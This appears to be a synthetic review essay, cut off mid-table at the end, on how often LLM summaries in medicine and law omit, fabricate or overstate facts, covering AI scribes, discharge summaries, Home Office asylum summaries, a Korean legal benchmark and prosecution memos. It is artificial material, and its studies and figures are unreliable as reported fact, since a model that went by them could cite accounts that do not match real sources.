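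The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because a doctor catching up on the current hospital stay does not need most of a long record, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether the other notes contained anything important. The tool's inconsistency is more troubling. When it generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A doctor who regenerates a summary may therefore lose a fact from the first version, and checking one version is not a reliable way to judge the next.

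### Notes from AI scribes

An AI scribe has much less to condense, because it works from a conversation that usually lasts minutes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a pilot at UC Davis in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of the rated notes and fabrications in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had included something from the visit by mistake or attributed it to the wrong person. One note recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

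The physicians thought that 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these notes included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. The physicians had been present at the visits, so they were well placed to notice missing content. But they had volunteered to try the scribe and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the rating form, so they may have missed subtle errors.

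The most detailed study of scribes, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), uses LLMs to find the errors. Fox's team ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial products and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026 and the rest in June. No real patients took part. Fifty-seven of the consultations came from the collection of mock British consultations that Tortus had used, 45 were simulated American visits, and Fox's team wrote the other 40.

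Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these separately, with instructions to reject it if there was any defensible reason to do so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which affected 177 notes, or 31.3%.

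The six largest groups of findings were:

| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 111 | 33 | Paracetamol at half the prescribed dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note contained only the advice |
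| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" became August 9, 2026 |
| Physical examinations that never happened | 42 | 10 | Examination findings from a telephone call |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that reception had yet to arrange |

Some of these errors could be dangerous. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

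Two of the three products recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. During one call the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note still had an examination section describing the rash. The scribes had apparently rewritten the patient's own account of the symptoms as the clinician's observations, which a later reader would give more weight than they deserved. All 42 findings come from ten consultations, and Fox and colleagues did not know how many of the other consultations took place remotely, so the rate of this error is unknown.

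The 31.3% should not be taken as the rate for scribes in general. The products had no access to a patient record, which would normally supply a name and sex, and the rate falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. The rate also varied with the source of the consultation, from 13.5% for one set that the team had written to 43.4% for the mock British consultations, so a different mixture would have produced a different overall rate. The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but the one with the lowest rate received a written transcript while the other two worked from audio. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have some commercial interest in buyers worrying about errors.

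The census also allows a rough test of whether errors are independent. There were 1.09 findings per note, and if they had fallen at random, about 67% of notes would have had at least one. Only 31.3% did. But different searches often found the same error, and one estimate by Fox and colleagues puts the number of distinct errors at about 265, or 0.47 per note. Scattered at random, these would affect 37% of notes, which is not far above the actual figure. Their other method of removing duplicates leaves between 352 and 529 errors, which would affect 46% to 61% of notes. Errors seem to cluster, but how much depends on which findings count as the same error.

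### How the review standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much of their result came from their instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again. They kept the evidence and settings the same but now instructed the model to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

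| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%, so the same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97% depending on the instruction. Even with the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Both instructions are reasonable. The strict one suits a claim that must be defended against a vendor's objections, while the lenient one is closer to how a careful doctor checks a note before signing it.

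Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and accepted 32 of 33. They also accepted all 13 possible errors in the samples that the models had rated important and then rejected, which suggests that the strict instruction made the models discard many real errors. But the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items, so it is impossible to tell whether they were inclined to agree with anything presented to them as an error.

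The standard also affects which errors appear most common. The strict reviewers accepted 32.2% of the possible errors involving a dose or measurement, 24.6% of the possible fabrications and only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A reviewer can confirm a wrong dose by checking the transcript, but must judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The reviewers also counted a fact as included if it appeared anywhere in the note, as OmitEHR's coverage check does, which accounted for 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues examined.

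As a result, omissions made up 23.1% of the census findings, far below their share in human audits. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and safety of AI-enabled scribe technology*, had resident doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and mark the errors in the notes. Two reviewers sorted the 127 errors into categories. Omissions were 83% of the errors for one product and 54% for the other, which also produced a lot of irrelevant or misplaced text. In two other audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 76% and 86% of errors.

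These shares can also mislead because a product that stops fabricating will have a higher share of omissions among its errors, even if it omits no more than before. The share of notes that contain an omission does not have this problem. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that physicians reported at UC Davis. The two studies looked for errors very differently, so the agreement may be partly luck.

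Stanford's research suggests a similar effect for hospital summaries. Physicians in the pilot reported omissions in a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries, whereas the OmitEHR reviewers, who had lists of possible omissions to check, confirmed omissions in nearly all of the same model's summaries. The pilot's more elaborate system for writing summaries may explain some of the difference, but the reviewers' lists probably explain more.

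### Comparison with what clinicians write

Clinicians make mistakes in their summaries too, so the rates above are weak evidence of whether LLM summaries are worse. In the fairest comparisons, reviewers judge both kinds of summary without knowing which is which.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. Two physicians from a pool of 22 reviewed each summary. The LLM's summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' averaged 1.82. Individual errors were about equally harmful in both, but because the LLM made more, its summaries scored 0.84 for overall potential harm, compared with 0.36 for the physicians'. Both scores are low on a scale that goes up to 7. The reviewers found the LLM's summaries more concise but less comprehensive, and had no significant preference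 overall.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) also used 100 admissions, at NYU Langone Health, but reached the opposite result on completeness. Ten residents spent ten minutes reviewing a patient's record and then three minutes improving each summary, without knowing whether a physician or the LLM had written it. They changed 31.5% of the LLM's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions and judged that the LLM's were more complete but contained more fabrications.

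The residents' editing may explain part of the conflict, because they could restore missing facts before anyone judged completeness. The physicians' summaries may also have been worse at NYU than at UCSF. Hospital doctors often write these summaries in a hurry, and an LLM's summary will look better next to a rushed one than a careful one. But the extra fabrications remained even after a resident had edited the text.

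Other comparisons mostly favour clinicians, though not by much. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored higher than the LLM's for completeness (4.16 to 4.00 out of 5), correctness (4.90 to 4.52) and patient safety (4.50 to 4.06). Fox and colleagues describe a study by Reddy and colleagues (2026) that compared eleven AI scribes with eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases. Thirty raters who did not know the source of each note preferred the human notes on every aspect of quality. However, the rating form they used is unreliable. When two people scored 220 emergency notes with the original version of the form, their scores were almost unrelated.

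Other evidence is more favorable to LLMs. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study by Van Veen and colleagues in which LLM summaries of radiology reports and other clinical records were as good as medical experts' 45% of the time and better 36% of the time. Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts in the Tortus study omitted less than GPT-4 but had slightly more hallucinations.

Asgari and colleagues also argue that their best prompts have lower error rates than humans. They rely on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The last of their four prompts produced 0.12 hallucinations and about two omissions per note. But different reviewers produced the two sets of figures under different instructions, and the scribe census suggests that these differences alone could account for the gap.

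Blinded reviews may also be slightly unfair to physicians. A physician who treated the patient can include a true detail that isn't in the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes may count it as a fabrication. An LLM working from the notes has no such information to add. Even so, physicians made fewer total errors at UCSF and fewer fabrications at NYU, so the current evidence slightly favours them on accuracy.

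### Results from older models

Most of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. GPT-4 wrote the notes in the Tortus study and the emergency summaries at UCSF. The UCSF comparison with physicians dates from July 2024, and the scribe at UC Davis and the Epic tool at UC San Diego are also 2024 versions. NYU's comparison used admissions from December 2023. *CREOLA*, Tortus's page about its study, says that models have improved since and probably make fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the Stanford summaries in 2025, also has successors. Only the scribe census clearly measures products as they were in the summer of 2026, although the Mount Sinai evaluation is probably recent too.

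Newer models very likely do better. In the UCSF emergency study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. But none of these studies repeats an earlier one with the same reviewers and a newer model, so nobody knows how far error rates have fallen since GPT-4.

Some omissions arose because the tool could accept only a limited amount of text, and had little to do with the model's ability. Physicians at UC San Diego mentioned this limit in 27 of their comments, more often than they mentioned confusing content.

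## Errors in summaries of case files, contracts and testimony

Few legal studies measure error rates in summaries, as the hospital studies do. The UK Home Office has reported how many AI summaries of asylum interviews its specialists rejected, but not what was wrong with them. Other legal studies test related behaviour, such as whether a model can detect a faulty summary of a judgment or how readily it recommends prosecution.

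### Why legal text is easy to summarise wrongly

In legal documents, the words that change a rule's meaning can be dozens of pages away from the rule. An exception can reverse the rule for the reader it applies to, as when a lease bans subletting except within the tenant's own group. A defined term can look like ordinary English but mean something narrower. If a contract defines "Fees" as the monthly subscription alone, most people who read "the fees" in a summary will wrongly assume they include the set-up charge.

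A model can follow a cross-reference in a contract only if it has received the clause referred to. In a system that uses retrieval, a question about liability will probably bring up the clause headed "Limitation of liability", but the search may well miss a definition on page 2 that doesn't contain the word "liability".

Case files also mix allegations with findings. Claim forms, police reports and witness statements contain allegations, which a court may later accept or reject. A summary that says "The driver ran a red light" presents an allegation as a finding if it is based on the other driver's statement rather than a court's ruling. AI scribes made a similar mistake when they recorded patients' accounts of their symptoms as examination findings.

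Judgments are even harder to summarize because an appeal court usually sets out the lower court's reasoning before deciding whether it was right, often in the same tone as its own. Suppose the lower court held that a tenant had accepted a defect in the building, and the appeal court writes "We disagree" twenty paragraphs later. A summary that takes the holding from the earlier passage will report the opposite of what the appeal court decided.

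### A liability cap without its exceptions

Suppose a software company stores a retailer's customer records for £10,000 a month. Their contract, invented for this example, includes these terms:

- Clause 1: "IP Indemnity" means the supplier's obligation under clause 11.3.
- Clause 11.3: The supplier will pay all the retailer's losses and legal costs if anyone claims that the software infringes their intellectual property.
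- Clause 14.2: Except for breach of clause 9 (Confidentiality) and the IP Indemnity, neither party's total liability will exceed the Fees for the previous twelve months.

A model might write: "Each party's liability is capped at twelve months' fees, currently £120,000." The sentence is fluent and the figure is right, but it omits the exceptions to the cap. The table shows what the supplier would owe after three different events, assuming the retailer can prove its losses.

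| Event | Retailer's loss | Supplier owes, going by the summary | Supplier owes under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service fails for a week | £300,000 | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| An employee of the supplier leaks customer records | £900,000 | £120,000 | £900,000 |
| A competitor sues the retailer over the software | £2,000,000 | £120,000 | £2,000,000 |

Either side could lose money by relying on the summary. The supplier might buy only £120,000 of insurance and have to pay the other £780,000 of a £900,000 claim itself after a leak. The retailer might settle a claim of that size for £120,000 because its managers think that is the most they can recover.

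Leaving out the exceptions is a material omission that also overstates the cap. A check for fabrications would not catch this, because the cap is real.

Copying the exceptions from clause 14.2 would only partly solve the problem. A manager who reads "except for breach of confidentiality and the IP Indemnity" learns that some liability is uncapped, but not that it includes the full cost of someone else's lawsuit. To explain that, the model has to trace the defined term to clause 1 and then to clause 11.3. A tight word limit is a poor reason for leaving this out, because one sentence can cover it: "Liability is capped at £120,000, except for breaches of confidentiality and claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property, which have no cap."

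### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, interviews claimants, and a transcript can run to 50 pages or more. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to condense the transcript for the official deciding the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units. In May and June 2024, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Over both periods, the group with the tool logged 334 cases and the comparison group logged 95.

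Technical specialists read every summary before it went to a decision-maker, and they removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Decision-makers in the tool group reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than the comparison group, which implies a review normally takes about 72 minutes. The decision-makers reported these times themselves, and the times don't include the specialists' work.

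The users' opinions come from a survey of only 26 people. About 20 of them (77%) said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 (42%) felt it contained the right amount of information. The widely repeated figure that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries therefore amounts to about six people.

Quality reviewers checked a sample of the decisions and found similar results in both groups. None of the users interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. These findings are mildly reassuring, but the Home Office did not report how many decisions the reviewers checked. More importantly, the decision-makers saw only summaries that specialists had already approved, so the pilot tested a safer arrangement than giving officials unchecked summaries.

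The Home Office has never published a breakdown of the rejected 9%. Its evaluation does not separate inaccurate summaries from incomplete ones, describe what was missing, or estimate how many errors could have changed a decision. The 9% could include both a summary that misspelled a village's name and one that left out an account of torture. In April 2026, the minister then responsible for asylum answered a parliamentary question about error rates by repeating only the 9% and 23% figures (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

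The tool went into operation a week later, as Norris told Parliament. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which was already old by then. The group, a digital rights organisation, wants the Home Office to suspend the tool. The Home Office has not published the prompt.

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) draws on the department's replies to freedom of information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Specialists then reviewed 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 of those failed again.

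According to the Electronic Immigration Network's news report *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the campaigners conclude that specialists found 22% of the sample unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second. Both figures are well above the pilot's 9%, but the reviewers used different criteria. A summary in live use fails if specialists do not find it useful for learning the case, or if they score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that this score cannot make a summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. The live failure rate could therefore be higher than 22% by the pilot's standard, although specialists may already be rejecting badly incomplete summaries as not useful.

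The Open Rights Group also criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. The percentage is a rough estimate because the department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If the specialists chose them at random, 203 summaries are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, even if they are a small share of the total. But the checks do almost nothing for a claimant whose summary is bad, since it will very probably not be in the sample.

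That leaves the decision-maker, who must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes a little too far, because users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and an official returning to a familiar case can reasonably spend less time on the transcript. Still, a saving of a third is large enough that some of it probably comes from skimming. The pilot summaries also gave no references to the transcript, so doubtful sentences were slow to check.

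Claimants are the people most likely to notice a missing fact, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it uses AI.

The tool was still in use in October 2026. The inspector of borders and immigration had asked the Open Rights Group for information while planning the next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office said it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations. The campaigners have obtained a legal opinion that the Home Office's use of the tool is probably unlawful.

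### Court judgments in Korea

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests how well models handle four tasks in Korean courts: summarising judgments, finding relevant precedents, identifying legal issues, and matching evidence to the claims it supports. In the summary task, each model reads a judgment and a prepared summary, then answers yes or no to whether the summary is right, rather than writing its own. The false summaries contain planted errors, such as an invented citation or a missing step in the court's reasoning. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the 1,414 items across the four tasks.

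The researchers tested 13 models. These are the results for five of them, averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Overall | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.835 | 0.933 | 0.533 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.781 | 0.883 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.771 | 0.889 | 0.470 |
| kt-midm-2.0-base | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.614 |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.331 |

The scores are macro-F1, which weights the yes and no answers equally and has a maximum of 1. When the two answers are equally common, guessing scores about 0.5 and answering yes every time scores about 0.33. GPT-5.4 therefore rejected hallucinations very well but rejected omissions barely better than guessing would.

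Finding precedents was the hardest task and lowered the overall omission scores, but omission scores were also low for summaries. On summary items, the 13 models averaged 86.3% accuracy for hallucinations and 60.0% for omissions. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 58.2% on both.

The wording of the question may explain part of this gap. The sample prompts ask whether a summary is "accurate", and many people would call a true but incomplete summary accurate. The omission test for summaries is also small, with 55 statements. The models only judged summaries, so the scores don't show how often a model omits something when writing one. The scores are more relevant to using an LLM judge to check another model's summary, and for omissions they are discouraging.

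One example in *TriBench-Ko* is a 2002 Supreme Court judgment about a mortgage contract. The Court held the contract void because the plaintiff, who had a low IQ, lacked the capacity to make it. It rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. A.X-3.1-Light, a Korean model, accepted a prepared summary that wrongly stated that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court.

A summary of an appeal can contain this same reversal, but A.X-3.1-Light's answer is poor evidence that models are misled by it, because the model answered yes to every item in the benchmark.

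Qwen3.5-9B made a more worrying mistake on the same judgment by accepting a summary that gave the correct outcome but left out the Supreme Court's answer to the lower court. The Court had explained why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the plaintiff understood the contract. A lawyer whose client had also signed in person would need that reasoning but could not tell from the summary that it existed. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to only about half of all items, so a habit of agreeing doesn't explain the error.

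### Criminal case files

An omission from a police summary of a criminal case file can help either side. Leaving out that a witness saw the attacker only in the dark makes the prosecution's case look stronger than it is, while leaving out that the witness had known the attacker for years makes it look weaker.

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, describe how summary errors can affect criminal cases in England and Wales. Police prepare a case summary, the MG5 form, before anyone decides whether to charge the suspect. An error in it could lead to an unjustified charge, or to a lesser charge or none despite strong evidence. Errors in the evidence can also affect a defence lawyer's advice about whether to plead guilty. If the defendant pleads guilty, the MG5 becomes the basis of the prosecution and is not tested at trial.

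Correcting an error does not always undo the damage. When Hertfordshire police tried out a tool that drafts witness statements, one draft described a woman's height and hair, though nobody had described her in the interview. An officer can delete such a line, but Calder and colleagues argue that the police should still list the draft among the unused material in the case. The defence could then use the draft to suggest that the witness had changed their story. Omissions can also cause problems, because a model's safety filters may remove swear words from a transcript or summary when a suspect's exact words can be essential to proving an offence.

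Calder and colleagues identify 17 risks of using LLMs in policing but do not measure how often they occur. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, did run a large experiment, though on recommendations to prosecute rather than on summaries. They took 20 real US police reports about shoplifting and drug offences and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 memos about whether to bring charges. They varied four things:

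- the suspect's name and race
- whether the user was a prosecutor or a defence lawyer
- whether the instructions were brief or detailed
- whether the report contained a legal flaw, which could be anything from a small inconsistency to a fact that ruled out the offence

Each memo came with a score out of 100, with scores above 50 in favour of charges. The average score was above 50 in almost every condition, including 70.9 for a person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods. Race made no significant difference to the scores. With detailed instructions from a defence lawyer, a minor flaw lowered the score by about 4 points, a moderate flaw by 6 and a severe flaw by 35. With brief instructions from a defence lawyer, a severe flaw lowered it by only about 15 points.

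Some memos also omitted facts. In one shoplifting case, the police report mentioned that the suspects had paid for the items. The defence memo left this out and treated leaving without paying as a weakness in the defence's case. The omission is material because the payment could defeat the whole charge.

More often, the model seems to have included a flaw but given it too little weight. Memos written from detailed instructions frequently mentioned legal problems, but their scores fell substantially only when the flaw was severe. This error is less dangerous than omission for a lawyer who reads only the memo, who can still see the problem and disagree about its importance.

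The experiment is weaker evidence of a pro-prosecution slant than Pulvino and colleagues suggest. Their defence prompts were meant to show what a defence lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do. Predicting charges is a reasonable response to such prompts and doesn't show a bias toward the prosecution. Many US prosecutors' offices now divert or dismiss minor cases like these, but the study had no prosecutors score the same reports, so it is hard to know how far the model's scores were above normal practice.

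The model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is also very old. Pulvino and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that newer models will have their own biases, which is likely, but those biases may not favour prosecution. They also mention that Justice Elena Kagan of the US Supreme Court praised Claude's work on a difficult constitutional question about the right to confront witnesses. Her praise is only one judge's opinion, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure to give constitutional problems enough weight is weak evidence of how current models behave. *The AI Blind Spot* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, nevertheless presents the result as a finding about generative AI in general and doesn't mention which model the researchers used.

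A better reason to expect some slant to persist is that the source record is often one-sided. A police report gives the arresting officers' account. Even a faithful summary will reproduce that account, and a careless one will present their allegations as facts. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on predicting verdicts. Researchers usually take the facts of each case from the written judgment, where the narrative often leans towards guilt, and this biases the models towards the prosecution's view.

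The choice of test cases can hide this slant. Most tests of verdict prediction use only cases that prosecutors decided to pursue, so a model that always favours prosecution may do well on them. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, built a test from 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors, including decisions to drop a case because the evidence was insufficient or the suspect was not criminally liable. A model strongly slanted towards prosecution would get many of the dropped cases wrong. Running current models on such cases would be a much better test than repeating the GPT-3.5 experiment.

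### Comparisons with lawyers

Lawyers also miss exceptions and misread judgments, so models' legal summaries need to be compared blind with lawyers' summaries, as was done with hospital summaries at UCSF and NYU. The Home Office pilot did not allow this because its comparison group worked from the transcripts and wrote no summaries.

In *GAVEL*, Dou and colleagues compared models' summaries with experts', but they treated the experts' summaries as the correct answer, so their measure cannot show whether a model found something important that the experts missed. Other lawyers could judge this by reviewing both sets of summaries without knowing who or what wrote each one.

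Pulvino and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schwarcz and colleagues in which law students were much more productive at basic legal tasks when they used AI tools. That is a good reason for a law firm to want the tools, but it doesn't establish how often a student working quickly with AI would miss the exceptions to a liability cap, which is what the client needs to know.

The best-known error rates for legal AI measure what models know about case law, not how accurately they summarise documents. Dahl and colleagues (2024), cited in *TriBench-Ko*, found that LLMs hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time on questions about US federal cases. A model summarising a contract is given the text, so it should invent much less, but it can still leave out a clause.

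## When a summary is more certain than its source

A summary overstates its source when it states a claim more confidently or more broadly than the source does, whether or not the claim is true. The summary of the liability cap did this. If a radiologist reports a "possible fracture" and the summary reads "fracture", the summary overstates the report even if a later scan confirms the break.

An overstated claim is easier to miss than a fabricated one because it always has some basis in the source. A reader who searches the radiologist's report for "fracture" will find the word, even if the summary overstated the finding.

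Overstatement also differs from poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a model that states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Suppose radiologists report a "possible fracture" in 100 patients, of whom 30 have one. If the summaries drop "possible", they are false for 70 patients but overstate the report for all 100. A model could be well calibrated on medical questions and still make this mistake, because the summary should convey the radiologist's confidence rather than the model's.

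A cautiously worded summary can still overstate its source. "The trial suggests that the drug may help people with diabetes" is too broad if the trial enrolled only teenagers.

### Forms of overstatement

These examples are invented:

| Form | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge dropped | "Possible fracture" becomes "fracture" | "Probably enforceable" becomes "enforceable" |
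| A scope widened | A drug that helped adults under 65 becomes "effective" | A ruling on one lease's repair clause becomes a rule for all leases |
| A report turned into an observation | "Patient says the knee is swollen" becomes "knee swollen on examination" | "A neighbour told the officer the door was open" becomes "the officer found the door open" |
| An allegation turned into a fact | "Her ex-husband alleges that she misuses painkillers" becomes "misuses painkillers" | "The tenant alleges that the landlord knew about the damp" becomes "the landlord knew about the damp" |

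AI scribes have recorded physical examinations for telephone calls, presenting reports as observations. They also record proposals as things that happened. In the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, a doctor offered a patient a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. Another clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately switched to a wrist brace, but two of the three products recorded the splint as fitted.

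The frequency of this error is hard to establish. One search in the census, for plans or possibilities written up as done or definite, produced 552 proposed errors. The strict reviewers accepted only 25 of them (4.5%), a lower share than for any other kind of error, including omissions. Reviewers told to reject a proposed error whenever the summary's wording is defensible can usually find some defence for firm wording, so the low share probably reflects the instructions more than the scribes' accuracy.

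### Overgeneralised research findings

Much of the evidence on widened scope comes from summaries of research papers, which a busy doctor may read in place of the papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles from leading journals, written by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

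- described whole categories of people or things, as in "parental warmth is protective", with no mention of how many or which ones
- used the present tense for a result
- recommended an action

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

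| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to widen a source's claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler explanation may be that the models don't treat a widened claim as inaccurate, so a prompt for accuracy didn't steer them away from it.

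Some of the changes could affect treatment. One trial found that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In LLaMA's summary, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, with no mention of the dose, the period or the placebo. But the count also includes changes that few doctors would care about. Another abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats. ChatGPT's summary had "does not significantly increase", and the change of tense was enough to count. The rates in the table are therefore much higher than the rate of dangerous overstatements.

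Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries generalised no more than the original articles did, while the LLM summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain a generalised conclusion than the experts'. That wording somewhat overstates the difference, because the figure is an odds ratio of 4.85. If 30% of the experts' summaries contained such a conclusion, about 68% of the LLM summaries would, a little over twice as many.

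These experts were also a demanding comparison because they were specialists writing for other doctors. Press officers and journalists do worse. Earlier research suggests that about 30% of scientific findings are inflated by the time they appear in the media. The better models can match even specialists on general accuracy. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists rated summaries of the headache literature without knowing who or what had written them. The specialists' own summaries scored 9.14 out of 10 for correctness, compared with 9.12 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 8.16 for GPT-4o. Raters deducted points for misinterpreting a paper, but the form had no separate category for overstating one, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the summaries preserved hedges.

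It is unclear why models widen claims. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident, broadly useful ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated general scientific claims more highly than lay readers did, so models may overuse such claims because they rate them so favorably.

### Lost hedges and newer models

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured changes in certainty directly. They gave five models single sentences from research papers and chest X-ray reports to reword. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each new sentence with the original, without knowing which was which, and decided which expressed the main finding with more certainty. If *c* is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

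$$\delta = c(\text{new text}) - c(\text{original})$$

δ is positive when a summary overstates the source's certainty and negative when the summary understates it. One X-ray report listed a lung disease among the possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease.

Certainty changed in up to 75% of outputs when models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports. The figures for X-ray reports were much lower, at 24% to 38% for paraphrases and 13% to 27% for plain-language versions for patients. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, so between a third and two fifths of their changes were understatements. These can also do harm, for example if a definite fracture becomes a possible one.

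These rates are fairly uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. The 129 people who checked a sample of the comparisons had an agreement score of only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini matched their average view better than a typical individual did, so it was a reasonable choice of judge. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker, so ordinary reports may contain fewer to lose.

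Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, swapped terms in 300 CT and MRI reports, had six models summarise both versions for patients, and checked whether the summaries reflected the changes. Summaries by GPT-5-mini, the best of the six, missed 22.3% of the changes to expressions of certainty, and missed changes to anatomical terms and to descriptions such as "substantial" about as often.

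Not all of these failures are overstatements. If a report changes from "probable" to "possible", a plain-language summary might reasonably use "may" for both. Some failures could also be mistakes by the judge, GPT-5, because a change counted as missed whenever GPT-5 left it off its list of differences. GPT-5 agreed with radiologists about as well as two radiologists agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high.

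The best evidence on the newest models comes from outside medicine and law. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one LLM agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. On one set of research questions, these shares of conclusions scored 3 or more, meaning that they were materially stronger or broader than the evidence:

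| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
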